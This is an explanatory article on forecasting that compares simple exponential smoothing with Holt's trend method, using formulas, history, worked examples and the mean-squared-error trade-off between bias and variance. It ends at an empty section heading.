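# Simple and Holt exponential smoothing: when a flat forecast has the lower mean squared error

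## The two methods and how their forecasts are scored

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a time series from its own past values. A time series is a set of measurements made at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly population. The methods average the past values, giving the newest the most weight, and they need little enough computation to run on thousands of products at once. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, counts them among the standard methods of business forecasting.

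The two simplest exponential smoothing methods differ in how they treat growth. Simple exponential smoothing, or simple smoothing, estimates the current level of a series and forecasts that value for every future period. Holt's method also estimates how much the series gains or loses each period and extends that change in a straight line. Even when a series is growing, Holt's method can be less accurate than simple smoothing, because it has to estimate the growth rate from noisy data, and an error in that estimate adds up over many periods. Which method is more accurate depends on the series, how far ahead the forecast reaches, and how it is scored.

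The level of a series is its estimated current value with the noise smoothed out. Noise is random variation around the level that carries no information about later periods, such as the effect of a rainy Saturday or of a customer who happened to order twice. The trend, or slope, is the estimated change in the level per period. Level and trend are both estimates, and the quantities they estimate are called the "true level" and "true trend". A drift is a trend that stays fixed as new data arrive.

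The forecast origin is the last period whose data the forecast may use, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the period forecast. A forecast for June that uses data through April has April as its origin and a horizon of 2. A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. In-sample errors come from the data used to fit the method, while post-sample errors come from later data held back from fitting. Post-sample errors are the better guide to how well a method will forecast in use.

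### From submarines to spare parts

According to Gardner's (2006) review, *Exponential smoothing*, Robert G. Brown was an operations research analyst for the US Navy in 1944 when he worked on a model for tracking submarines. A mechanical computing device, the ball-disk integrator, used the tracking information to estimate a target's velocity and the angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges. The model was essentially simple smoothing of continuous data. In the early 1950s Brown adapted it to data that arrive in separate periods, added methods for trends and seasons, and used it to forecast demand for spare parts in Navy stores. The Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems because it needed less stored data than a moving average.

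Charles C. Holt independently developed a similar method for trends, with funding from the Office of Naval Research, and described it in a 1957 memorandum. The motive was commercial as much as naval. In a short memoir, Holt (2004) recalls a widespread need for a workable way to forecast sales of individual products. The memorandum was not published until 2004, when the *International Journal of Forecasting* reprinted it as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages*. The memorandum covers series that have no trend or grow by a steady amount or percentage, with or without a seasonal pattern.

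Holt's ideas became widely known through a test by Winters (1960). *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* applied the full system, with level, trend and seasonal factors, to three sales series: a cooking utensil, one size and colour of paint, and cellars dug for prefabricated houses. Winters used the first two or three years of each series to set the initial estimates, then forecast the remaining years one period ahead, each time using only the figures up to that point.

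The scores were standard deviations of the forecast errors. For the cooking utensil, the exponential system scored 479, against 733 for an average of the last two periods and 512 for a seasonally adjusted average of the last full year. It also had lower errors on paint (83.5 against 177.9 and 97.5) and on cellars (19.0 against 28.6 and 22.6). These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because Winters picked the best smoothing weights for each series by trying many combinations on the test periods themselves, and the other methods had no comparable tuning. Some single sets of weights, applied to all three series, still beat both other methods on every one, though Winters chose those in the same way. The test did not directly measure whether including a trend improved the forecasts, since neither of the other methods was simple smoothing.

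### Simple smoothing

Write yₜ for the value observed in period t and Lₜ for the level once that value is in. The smoothing constant α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new observation. The recurrence form of the method, the one in which Brown and Holt both worked, is:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁

The new level is a compromise between what just happened and what the old level was. From an origin n, the forecast at every horizon is simply the latest level:

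ŷₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ

The hat marks a forecast. The right-hand side does not contain h, so the forecasts from any one origin lie on a horizontal line. The line moves up or down when another observation arrives and the forecaster computes a new level.

The same method has an error-correction form. The previous level was the forecast for period t, so the one-step error is eₜ = yₜ − Lₜ₋₁. Multiply out the recurrence form, collect the terms in α, and it becomes:

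Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

If the last forecast was too low, the next one rises by a fraction α of the error. *Exponential Smoothing*, a teaching chapter from the University of Houston's business school, compares this to a thermostat. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, interprets α as the share of each error attributed to a real change in the level rather than a one-off. When α = 1, the method treats every error as a permanent change, so the forecast is just the last observation, while at α = 0 the level stays where it started.

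The word "exponential" comes from what happens when one substitutes the equation into itself. Replace Lₜ₋₁ by its own formula, then Lₜ₋₂ by its formula, and so on back to the starting level L₀:

Lₙ = αyₙ + α(1 − α)yₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿL₀

Each step into the past multiplies the weight by 1 − α. The Houston chapter applies this to a year of monthly passenger counts at an airport in Victoria, Texas, with α = 0.3. December gets a weight of 0.30, November 0.21, and October 0.147. The level at the end of December is 30.48, which is the forecast for each of the next twelve months. The weights on the data and on the starting level add up to one. With only a few observations, the starting level keeps a noticeable share of the weight, about 12% after six periods at α = 0.3.

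In simple exponential smoothing, the weighted average age of the observations behind a forecast is 1/α periods, counting the latest observation as one period old. At α = 0.3, that is about 3.3 periods. Nau points out that the forecasts lag behind trends and turning points by roughly this much. A smaller α makes the forecasts steadier but lengthens the lag. If the series has no lasting direction, the lag is tolerable because the smoothing reduces the effect of noise, but if the series keeps rising, the forecasts will be consistently too low.

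### Holt's method

Holt's method deals with the lag by carrying a second estimate, the trend Tₜ, with its own smoothing constant γ, also between 0 and 1. The recurrence form has two updating equations and a forecast:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = γ(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)Tₜ₋₁

ŷₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ + hTₙ

The level equation is the same as in simple smoothing, except that it adds one period's trend to the old level before averaging the result with the new observation. The trend equation then uses the latest change in the level as a noisy measurement of growth and averages it with the previous trend. The forecasts lie on a straight line that starts from the latest level and changes by Tₙ each period.

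The one-step forecast was Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁, so the error is now eₜ = yₜ − Lₜ₋₁ − Tₜ₋₁. The level equation rearranges to:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

It follows that the level has changed by Tₜ₋₁ + αeₜ. Put that change into the trend equation, and the two terms in Tₜ₋₁ add back up to a whole one:

Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ + αγeₜ

Each forecast error therefore changes both the level and the trend. The level moves by a fraction α of the error, and the trend by a much smaller fraction, α times γ. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, an observation 10 units above its forecast raises the level by 3 units more than the trend alone would have done, and raises the trend by 0.6 per period. The change in level adds the same 3 units to the forecast for every future period, while the change in trend adds 0.6 for each period ahead, which comes to another 3 units by the fifth period.

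Other texts may use a different symbol for the trend constant or multiply it by a different quantity. Many authors write β where γ stands here. In the Houston chapter, the "trend weight" multiplies the error directly, so it corresponds to the product αγ. A trend weight of 0.06 there is equivalent to γ = 0.2 with α = 0.3 here. Gardner (2005), in the working-paper version of *Exponential smoothing*, complained of an "appalling variety" of notation, with some authors changing theirs from one paper to the next.

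The damped trend is the variant that matters most for choosing between the two methods. It shrinks the trend at each further period ahead (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985, *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*).

### What γ = 0 does

It is tempting to think that turning off the trend constant turns Holt's method into simple smoothing. That is only half right. With γ = 0 the trend equation becomes Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁, so the trend stays for good at whatever starting value T₀ the forecaster gave it. The method is then:

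Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + T₀ + αeₜ

ŷₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ + hT₀

This is exactly simple smoothing if T₀ is zero. Otherwise, it is simple smoothing with a drift, and its forecasts still slope.

A fitted γ of zero is evidence that the trend is steady, or that the data are too noisy for revisions to improve the forecasts, rather than evidence that there is no trend. This distinction dates from the first tests. On the cellars series, the best weights Winters found were 0.4 for the level and zero for both the trend and the seasonal factors. Winters explained that the zeros meant keeping the original estimates unchanged, and read them as a sign that the trend and seasonal pattern had barely shifted over the period. The forecasts kept using the trend estimated from the first three years.

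Nau fitted Holt's method to a series of about a hundred observations, and the software's best-fitting trend constant was 0.008. With a constant that close to zero, the method was in effect estimating one long-run slope for the whole sample. Nau described the result as almost the same model as simple smoothing, which was true for this series because the slope was small relative to the noise.

### Squared error and its three parts

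To compare forecasts one needs a score. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared forecast errors. For m errors e₁ to eₘ:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₘ²) / m

The square root of the mean squared error, the RMSE, has the advantage of being in the same units as the data. The mean absolute error and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are common alternatives that avoid squaring. The mean absolute error averages the absolute values of the errors, and the MAPE averages them as percentages of the actual values.

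Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight in the MSE. Suppose one method misses by 2 four times, and another misses by 1 three times and by 5 once. Both have a mean absolute error of 2, but their MSEs are 4 and 7. Whether this weighting is appropriate depends on how the forecasts are used. It suits a warehouse that can absorb small shortages but not a large one. Nau recommends the RMSE to people who worry more about a few big mistakes than about many small ones, provided the errors are roughly normally distributed.

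For the question of trends, the useful thing about squared error is that its expected value splits cleanly into parts. Suppose the value to be forecast is y = μ + ε, where μ is what the series would show in that period without noise, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Call the forecast f. It depends on past data, and those data contained noise of their own, so with different luck f would have come out differently. Let E[f] be its average over all that luck. The error is then the sum of three pieces:

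y − f = ε + (μ − E[f]) + (E[f] − f)

Now square both sides and take the average. The future noise ε has nothing to do with the past noise that affected f, and both ε and E[f] − f average to zero, so all the cross-products vanish. What remains is:

E[(y − f)²] = σ² + (μ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The first term is unavoidable noise. If the true level wanders at random, its movements after the forecast origin also belong here, since past data can't be used to predict them. The second term is squared bias, the square of the forecast's average error, which arises when the forecast has the wrong shape or the method reacts too slowly. The last term is estimation variance, which measures how much the forecast varies because of noise in the past data.

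A second textbook chapter titled *Exponential Smoothing*, from an online course text on time series, also explains smoothing as a trade-off between bias and variance. The average of all past data has low variance but may be badly biased, while the last observation alone has little bias and high variance. Simple smoothing falls between them. Adding a trend involves the same trade-off. On a series with a true trend, a flat forecast is biased, and the bias increases by one period's growth with each further step ahead. Holt's method removes most of that bias but has higher variance.

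The error-correction equations show where the extra variance comes from. Suppose noise raises the last observation before the origin by one unit. Simple smoothing then raises its forecast by α at every horizon. Holt's method raises its forecast for h periods ahead by α from the level and hαγ from the trend, or α(1 + hγ) in total. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the increase is 0.36 one period ahead, 0.48 three periods ahead and 1.02 twelve periods ahead, compared with 0.30 at every horizon for simple smoothing. Winters's trials on the cooking utensil suggest how large this effect can be. With the other two weights held at 0.2 and 0.6, raising the trend constant from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the standard deviation of the errors from 487 to 605, and raising it to 1.0 increased it to 4,719.

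Leaving out a real trend lowers the expected squared error whenever it adds less squared bias than it removes in estimation variance. Noise adds the same amount to both methods' error, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Each method does better on some real series. The online textbook compares them on Singapore's population between 1960 and 2017, forecasting one year ahead from successive origins. On a scaled version of the RMSE, Holt's method scores 0.58 and simple smoothing 1.07. The population grows most years with little noise, so the flat forecast's error is mostly bias. Nau's series gains only about one unit per period, while typical forecast errors are near 100. On that series, the in-sample RMSE is 98.4 for simple smoothing, 98.9 for Holt's method with the fitted constants, and 100.9 for Holt's method with a larger trend constant of 0.1. Nau considers differences of this size negligible,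 and they are only in-sample, but adding a trend did not improve one-step-ahead accuracy on this series.

### Six observations, worked through

The example below applies both methods to the invented series 100, 104, 98, 103, 101, 106, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. Both methods start at a level of 100, and Holt's method starts with a trend of 0. Each row gives the forecast made one period earlier, the error, and the updated estimates.

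| Period | Actual | Simple: forecast | Error | Level | Holt: forecast | Error | Level | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 104 | 100.00 | 4.00 | 101.20 | 100.00 | 4.00 | 101.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 98 | 101.20 | −3.20 | 100.24 | 101.44 | −3.44 | 100.41 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 103 | 100.24 | 2.76 | 101.07 | 100.44 | 2.56 | 101.21 | 0.19 |
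| 5 | 101 | 101.07 | −0.07 | 101.05 | 101.40 | −0.40 | 101.28 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 106 | 101.05 | 4.95 | 102.53 | 101.44 | 4.56 | 102.81 | 0.44 |

The two methods give the same forecast for the second period, and it is 4 too low. Both then raise the level by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Holt's method also sets its trend to 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.24, so it forecasts 101.44 for the third period, while simple smoothing forecasts 101.20. The series then falls to 98, so Holt's method has the larger error, 3.44 compared with 3.20.

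At the end of period 6, simple smoothing forecasts 102.53 for every later period. Holt's method starts from a level of 102.81 and adds a trend of 0.44 per period, which gives 103.25, 103.68 and 104.12 for periods 7, 8 and 9. Nearly two-thirds of that trend comes from the final observation, 106, which raised it from 0.16 to 0.44.

In-sample, Holt's method looks slightly better, with an MSE of 9.22 against 9.73. Most of its advantage comes from period 6, where its forecast happened to be a little higher when the series jumped. Now let the next three values be 101, 104 and 100:

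| Horizon | Actual | Simple: forecast | Squared error | Holt: forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 102.53 | 2.35 | 103.25 | 5.04 |
| 2 | 104 | 102.53 | 2.15 | 103.68 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 100 | 102.53 | 6.42 | 104.12 | 16.97 |
| Mean | | | 3.64 | | 7.37 |

The order has reversed, and Holt's method now has about twice the post-sample MSE of simple smoothing, although its forecast at the second horizon was nearly exact. A single error of 4.12 accounts for more than three-quarters of its total squared error. The gap in mean absolute error is much narrower, at 2.23 for Holt's method and 1.84 for simple smoothing.

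Nau notes that any MSE equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean. Here the means account for most of the difference between the two methods' MSEs. Simple smoothing was too high by 0.87 on average and Holt's method by 2.02. The squares of these means are 0.75 and 4.06, and the variances are 2.89 and 3.31. Bias in the earlier formula is an average over all possible values of the noise, whereas each mean here comes from only three errors, which are far too few to distinguish bias from chance.

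The series also shows the two meanings of γ = 0, which differ in the starting trend. With γ = 0 and the other settings unchanged, Holt's method forecasts 102.53 at every horizon, the same as simple smoothing. If the trend instead starts at 0.5, the forecasts become 104.06, 104.56 and 105.06.

This example uses numbers chosen to show how simple smoothing can have the lower post-sample MSE, so it doesn't prove anything general about the two methods. If the next three values had been 103, 104 and 105, Holt's method would have had the lower MSE, at 0.31 compared with 2.82 for simple smoothing.

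## Choosing the smoothing constants and starting values

Both methods need a starting level and a value for α. Holt's method also needs a starting trend and a value for γ. Most software takes the starting values from the early data, runs the updating equations through the series, and adds up the squared one-step errors. It then repeats the run with other constants until it finds the ones with the smallest sum.

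The Economics Network's teaching case, *Forecasting using exponential smoothing*, applies this routine to house prices in the London borough of Lambeth. The simplest starting level is the first observation. EViews, the package used in the case, instead starts simple smoothing from the average of roughly the first half of the data, and Holt's trend from the average change over the first half. Another option, called backcasting, is to smooth the series from the last observation back to the first and use the level reached there as the starting level. Ledolter and Abraham (1984) examine how backcasting relates to least squares in *Some comments on the initialization of exponential smoothing*.

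Some procedures hold the starting values fixed during the search. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (2026), which extends the method from single numbers to probability distributions, does this so that every candidate set of constants starts from the same values. It also lets the user leave early errors, called the burn-in, out of the sum to reduce the influence of the starting values.

Some other procedures also estimate the starting values. For a given α, each error in simple smoothing is linear in the starting level, so least squares gives the best starting level directly. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) re-estimates the starting level at each forecast origin, using measurements of a salivary gland during cancer treatment. The estimates changed most in the early sessions with α = 0.25, the smallest value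 tried, and later settled near 18.0 for one series and 18.7 for another. With α = 1, the estimate is always the first observation, because the starting level then affects only the first error.

### What a search finds in six observations

The invented series from the previous section (100, 104, 98, 103, 101, 106) shows how much these choices can interact. The table gives the results with the earlier constants and with fitted ones. The post-sample values are again 101, 104 and 100.

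| Method | α | γ | Starting level | Starting trend | In-sample MSE | Post-sample MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, earlier constant | 0.30 | | 100 | | 9.73 | 3.64 |
| Simple, α fitted | 0.24 | | 100 | | 9.67 | 3.12 |
| Simple, α and starting level fitted | 0 | | 102 | | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Holt, earlier constants | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 9.22 | 7.37 |
| Holt, α and γ fitted | 0.14 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 8.05 | 10.96 |
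| Holt, least-squares line | 0 | any | 99.4 | 0.74 | 5.39 | 17.27 |

For simple smoothing, the best α is 0.24 if the level has to start at 100, and zero if the search can also choose the starting level. The first treats about a quarter of each error as a lasting change and the second treats none of it that way, yet their forecasts are close, at 102.15 and 102.00. For Holt's method, each closer fit to the six observations gives worse forecasts of the next three. Six points are too few to fit two constants, let alone two starting values as well, and the problem doesn't show in the in-sample column.

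The fitted α of zero comes partly from the fitting procedure. If the search chooses the starting level along with α, the sum of squared errors has a local minimum at α = 0 for any series that varies. At α = 0 the best starting level is the mean of the data, and the errors are the deviations from that mean, r₁ to rₙ. Raising α slightly changes the error in period t from rₜ to about rₜ − α(r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁). Because the deviations add up to zero, this raises the sum of squared errors from S to about S(1 + α), where S is the sum of the squared deviations. A search that begins near zero can therefore stop there even when a much larger α would fit better. For simple smoothing, this is easy to avoid by trying a grid of α values from 0 to 1 and choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

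Holt's method has two smoothing constants, and Gardner warns that its sum of squared errors may have several local minima. A search routine that only moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches, so Gardner advises starting it from several different places and comparing the results. Because each error changes the trend by αγ times the error, γ has almost no effect on the fit when α is close to zero, and the routine then has little information about which way to adjust γ.

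An estimate at the edge of the allowed range is worth checking. With α = 1, simple smoothing forecasts the last observation, which is right for a random walk, a series whose changes are pure chance. But the estimate of α can also be high because the series has a trend. If the series rises by b each period, the one-step forecast ends up too low by b/α, and a large α reduces this error. With γ = 0 the trend is fixed, and with γ = 1 it is the latest change in the level. In the table, the estimate of γ reached 1 partly because the level started too low and the trend made up the difference.

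### The best α for a wandering level

For one kind of series, theory gives the best α exactly. Suppose the true level μₜ follows a random walk and the forecaster sees it with noise added:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

Here ηₜ is the random change in the level and εₜ is the noise, and the two are independent of each other and over time. Let q be the variance of ηₜ divided by the variance of εₜ. The α with the lowest mean squared error is then:

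α = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

The formula comes from treating each update as a weighted average of the old level estimate and the new observation. All variances here are in units of the noise variance. If the error in the current level estimate has variance p, that variance grows to p + q by the next period because the true level moves. The new observation has an error variance of 1. The best average weights each estimate in proportion to the other's variance, so the new observation gets a weight of α = (p + q)/(p + q + 1). The variance of that average also equals α, so p = α once p stops changing between updates. Substituting α for p gives α² + qα − q = 0, and the formula is the positive solution.

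If q = 0.1, then q² + 4q = 0.41, whose square root is about 0.64, and α = (−0.1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.27. Changes in the level have a tenth of the noise's variance, but the best forecast still moves by more than a quarter of each error because those changes accumulate and noise does not. At q = 0.01 the best α is about 0.10, and at q = 1 it is about 0.62.

Muth (1960) showed that simple smoothing is the best possible forecast for a random walk observed with noise. He started from the economist Milton Friedman's proposal that people form expectations by exponential weighting, and worked backwards to the forecasting problem that this rule solves, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains. He also showed that the best forecast for the next period is the best for every later period, so the best forecast for such a series is flat.

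Theil and Wage, in *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* (1964), set out a probability model for the forecasting procedure and derived the weights that minimise the mean squared prediction error. Nerlove and Wage, in *On the Optimality of Adaptive Forecasting* (1964), showed that differencing a series from that model twice makes it stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour no longer shifts over time. They then applied the standard theory of prediction for stationary series and concluded that the forecasts were optimal "in a rather wide sense". A series that needs differencing twice has a wandering trend as well as a wandering level, so this result supports smoothing the trend when it keeps changing.

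The formula for α describes the long run, and the weights can differ early in a series. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, set out a family of exponentially weighted averages. The basic version needs no starting level because it divides by the total weight of the data so far. The newest observation in period t then has a weight of α/(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). With α = 0.3, that weight is 1 in the first period, 0.59 in the second and 0.34 by the sixth. For the six observations, this version gives a forecast of 102.87, compared with 102.53 from a starting level of 100.

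### How much a wrong α costs

Forecasters don't know q in practice, so they choose α by minimising squared errors. *Exponential Smoothing for Time Series of Random Objects* (2026) gives this practice a theoretical basis, both for ordinary numbers and for more complicated data such as distributions. If a smoothing model with some true α generated the data, the α with the smallest in-sample squared error approaches the true one as the series gets longer. Using a different α raises the expected squared error by at least the average squared distance between the two sets of forecasts. The increase therefore depends on how far apart the forecasts are, and quite different values of α can give similar forecasts.

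For the wandering level, one can calculate the damage. If the forecaster uses a constant a in place of the best α, the one-step MSE, in units of the noise variance, is:

1 + q + (a² + (1 − a)²q) / (a(2 − a))

With q = 0.1, the minimum MSE is 1.37, at a = 0.27. Any constant between 0.2 and 0.4 keeps the MSE within 3% of that minimum. The MSE is 7% above the minimum with a constant of 0.5, 15% above with 0.1, and 53% above with 1. So a rough estimate of α is usually good enough, though a very low or very high one can increase the MSE substantially.

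Johnston and Boylan (1994) concluded that α should not exceed 0.5. As Gardner reports their argument, the error of a simple smoothing forecast comes from random noise, sampling error in the estimates, and approximation error in the model. Noise is the largest source at short horizons and sampling error at longer ones, but approximation error eventually outweighs both. Johnston and Boylan considered it unwise to forecast beyond that point, which comes after a single period when α = 0.5. Gardner objected that they did not try to explain why a larger α is optimal for many series.

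Gardner seems right to object to a universal limit. In the formula above, α = 0.5 corresponds to q = 0.5, so the limit amounts to assuming that the variance of the level's changes is never more than half that of the noise. Some series have very little noise, and capping α on those will make the forecasts react too slowly.

The evidence is better for distrusting a large α estimated from a short series. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2023), in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, argue that small samples often produce constants that are too large, which makes forecasts overreact. They added a penalty on large constants to the squared-error criterion. In simulations with 28 observations per series, the penalty reduced the one-step-ahead RMSE by about 12% on average, and the RMSE over the next seven periods by about 5%. The gains were smaller in series of 420 observations.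 On one real series of 30 observations, the penalty cut α from 0.47 to 0.19. The forecasts became steadier, but the post-sample RMSE fell only from 5.57 to 5.49.

The penalty helped less when the method included a component that the series did not have, such as a trend. In those cases the average gain was about 5% one step ahead and under 2% over seven periods. One likely reason is that a γ near zero leaves the starting trend in the forecasts and lets later data correct it only slightly.

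### Starting values, fitting criteria and refitting

Across large collections of series, the details of fitting make little difference. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing: The effect of initial values and loss functions*, tested the effect of these details on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982. They fitted simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend, with starting values from least squares, backcasting and simpler rules. One of these rules set all starting values to zero, and another used the first observation as the level and the first change as the trend.

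Makridakis and Hibon also varied the loss function, the measure of error that the search minimises. They tried squared, absolute, percentage and cubed errors, as well as measures that penalised errors in one direction more than the other. Contrary to their expectations, neither the starting values nor the loss function affected post-sample accuracy in the great majority of cases. A second data set, from telecommunications, gave similar results.

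Gardner takes the study as support for the common practice of using least squares to get starting values and choosing constants between 0 and 1 that minimise the MSE. But the finding concerns averages over many series, and Makridakis and Hibon warned that it may not hold for a single series, especially one with large outliers. Because the MSE squares each error, one extreme observation can dominate the search for constants, so for such series Gardner suggests also fitting with absolute errors and comparing the two fits. The finding also doesn't justify mistakes such as the faulty starting values in the 1982 competition.

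Refitting made a clearer difference. Fildes and colleagues (1998) forecast 261 telecommunications series from several successive origins, using the same three methods as Makridakis and Hibon. They compared arbitrary constants, constants fitted once at the first origin, and constants refitted at every origin. Refitting at every origin gave the best results. Gardner, who reports the study, adds that these series were unusually well behaved and the result might not apply to others. On a short, noisy series, refitting could also make the constants vary widely from one origin to the next.

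### Constants that adapt

Adaptive smoothing changes α automatically as new errors arrive, so that α can stay low while the level is stable and rise when the level shifts. However, a large error looks the same at first whether the level has shifted or the noise was unusually large.

The early evidence went against adaptive smoothing. In Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition* (1983), Gardner compared ordinary simple smoothing with an adaptive version in the competition's results. Fixed constants won all 14 comparisons of one-step accuracy on the smaller set of 111 series. Gardner also cited a study with Dannenbring of 9,000 simulated series, in which the adaptive method tended to overreact to pure noise. This usually cancelled the benefit of its faster response to sudden shifts. A fixed α of 0.05 to 0.10 had a significantly lower MSE than the adaptive method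 when the mean was constant, and a fixed α of 0.30 to 0.40 did about as well when the mean shifted suddenly.

A later method did better. Taylor (2004) made α a smooth function of a variable Vₜ, such as the latest squared error:

αₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(a + bVₜ))

The function keeps αₜ between 0 and 1, and if b is negative, a larger error raises αₜ. Taylor made 25,704 one-step forecasts for 1,428 monthly series from the later M3 competition. According to Gardner, the method had the lowest MAPE of those tested, by a statistically significant margin. It did less well on the root mean squared percentage error, which gives more weight to large misses. The forecaster still has to estimate a and b.

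Results for adaptive methods with a trend are harder to reconcile. Mentzer and Gomes (1994) set the level constant of a seasonal form of Holt's method equal to the latest absolute percentage error, capped at 1. They reported the best results then known on the 1982 competition's data. When Taylor tried the same rule on the M3 series, it was the worst exponential smoothing method tested, and Gardner could find no explanation.

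### Oscillation in Holt's method

Some pairs of constants make Holt's forecasts swing up and down after a single unusual observation. Suppose the true level is constant and there is no further noise. Write dₜ for the distance between the one-step forecast made at period t and the true level. The two updating equations then combine into:

dₜ = (2 − α − αγ)dₜ₋₁ − (1 − α)dₜ₋₂

The solution oscillates when (2 − α − αγ)² is less than 4(1 − α), which simplifies to α < 4γ/(1 + γ)². This condition always holds when the constants are equal and strictly between 0 and 1.

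If a series stays at 100 apart from one value of 110, and both constants are 0.1, the next forecast is 101.1. The forecasts then drift down, and because the trend is negative by the time the level has recovered, they drop below 100 after 23 more observations. They reach a low near 99.83 and slowly climb back. A full cycle takes about 71 periods, close to the 72 periods of oscillation that Gardner gives for this case in the commentary edited by Armstrong and Lusk.

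Brown's version of trend smoothing avoids the problem by using one constant, a. It is equivalent to Holt's method with α = a(2 − a) and γ = a/(2 − a), which lies on the boundary of the condition. That gives the fastest response possible without overshooting, which is an advantage in theory, but Gardner found no evidence that what he called Holt's "rather obscene response functions" hurt accuracy. In the simulations with Dannenbring, the two methods rarely differed significantly in MSE, and Holt's had a slightly lower MSE one step ahead on most series because it could adjust the level and trend separately. Harrison (1967), in *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting*, calculated that, for a series with a changing trend and constants in the usual range, the standard error of Brown's one-step forecasts is at most 1.6% higher than Holt's.

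### Fitting for longer horizons

Forecasters usually choose the smoothing constants that minimise one-step errors, even when they need to forecast a year ahead. This can be a serious mismatch for Holt's method, because the forecast multiplies the trend by the horizon. If the estimated trend is wrong by 0.5 per period and there is no other error, the squared error is 0.25 one step ahead and 36 twelve steps ahead. Minimising only one-step errors therefore does little to rule out constants that produce such a trend.

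Svetunkov and Kourentzes, in *Model parameter estimation with trace forecast likelihood*, give formulas for how the error variance grows. Each assumes that the method matches the process behind the data. If the one-step variance is V, the variance h steps ahead is:

Simple smoothing: V(1 + (h − 1)α²)

Holt's method: V(1 + (α + αγ)² + (α + 2αγ)² + … + (α + (h − 1)αγ)²)

With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the forecast error variance twelve steps ahead is about twice the one-step variance for simple smoothing and 6.2 times for Holt's method. Halving γ to 0.1 reduces the ratio for Holt's method to 3.6. Even a modest change in γ has a large effect on the variance at long horizons, because γ is multiplied by a larger number in each successive term of the sum.

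One remedy is to minimise the squared errors at the horizon of interest. This shrinks the constants towards zero, more strongly at longer horizons. Svetunkov and Kourentzes consider this helpful when the model is wrong, since it can suppress movement in a component that the series doesn't need. The shrinkage makes the constants too small if the model is right. Muth's result means that the best α for a random walk observed with noise is the same at every horizon, so one-step errors are the better guide to it.

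## How large a trend must be before it pays to estimate it

If a series has a constant true trend, one can calculate how large the trend must be before estimating it gives a lower mean squared error than leaving it out. This minimum size depends heavily on whether the random movements in the series accumulate.

### A random walk with drift

The easiest case is a random walk with drift, where the series changes each period by a fixed amount b plus a random step:

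yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + ηₜ

The steps ηₜ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The series has no separate noise around its level, so the last observation is the level, and the flat forecast is simple smoothing with α = 1. The alternative is to estimate the drift and add it to the flat forecast. After n changes, the obvious estimate is their average, (yₙ − y₀)/n, which depends only on the first and last observations because the ones in between cancel. Its variance is σ²/n.

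Over the next h periods the series will move by hb plus h random steps, whose total variance is hσ². The flat forecast misses all of hb, while the other forecast misses h times the error in the estimated drift. So the two mean squared errors are:

Flat forecast: hσ² + h²b²

Forecast with estimated drift: hσ² + h²σ²/n

Both MSEs contain hσ². The remaining term is h²b² for the flat forecast and h²σ²/n for the forecast with estimated drift, so the horizon drops out of the comparison. The flat forecast has the lower MSE when b² < σ²/n, or |b| < σ/√n. Since σ/√n is the standard error of the estimated drift, the drift is worth estimating only if its true size exceeds that standard error.

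With 25 changes the threshold is 0.2σ. The table gives the MSE, in units of σ², for one drift below it and one above.

| True drift | Horizon | Flat forecast | With estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 1 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.1σ | 12 | 13.44 | 17.76 |
| 0.3σ | 1 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 0.3σ | 12 | 24.96 | 17.76 |

The same method is better one and twelve periods ahead, but choosing the wrong one raises the mean squared error (MSE) far more at twelve. When the drift is 0.1σ, estimating it raises the MSE by 3% one period ahead and by 32% twelve periods ahead. Halving the threshold to 0.1σ would require estimating the drift from 100 changes.

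When the drift is exactly 0.2σ, the MSEs are equal, but if the steps are normally distributed, the estimate is closer to the true drift than zero is in 68% of samples. The MSEs are still equal because the estimate has large errors in some of the other 32%.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) gives a similar condition for regression in general, taken from work by Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out a single term that belongs in the model lowers the expected squared prediction error when σ² exceeds the sum of squares that only that term can account for. For a drift b estimated from n changes, this sum is nb², which gives the same threshold of σ/√n. Omission helps when the data are noisy, the true coefficient is small, the sample is short, or the omitted term is highly correlated with the ones kept. Even if a flat forecast is more accurate, the trend may therefore still be present.

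### When the drift is unknown

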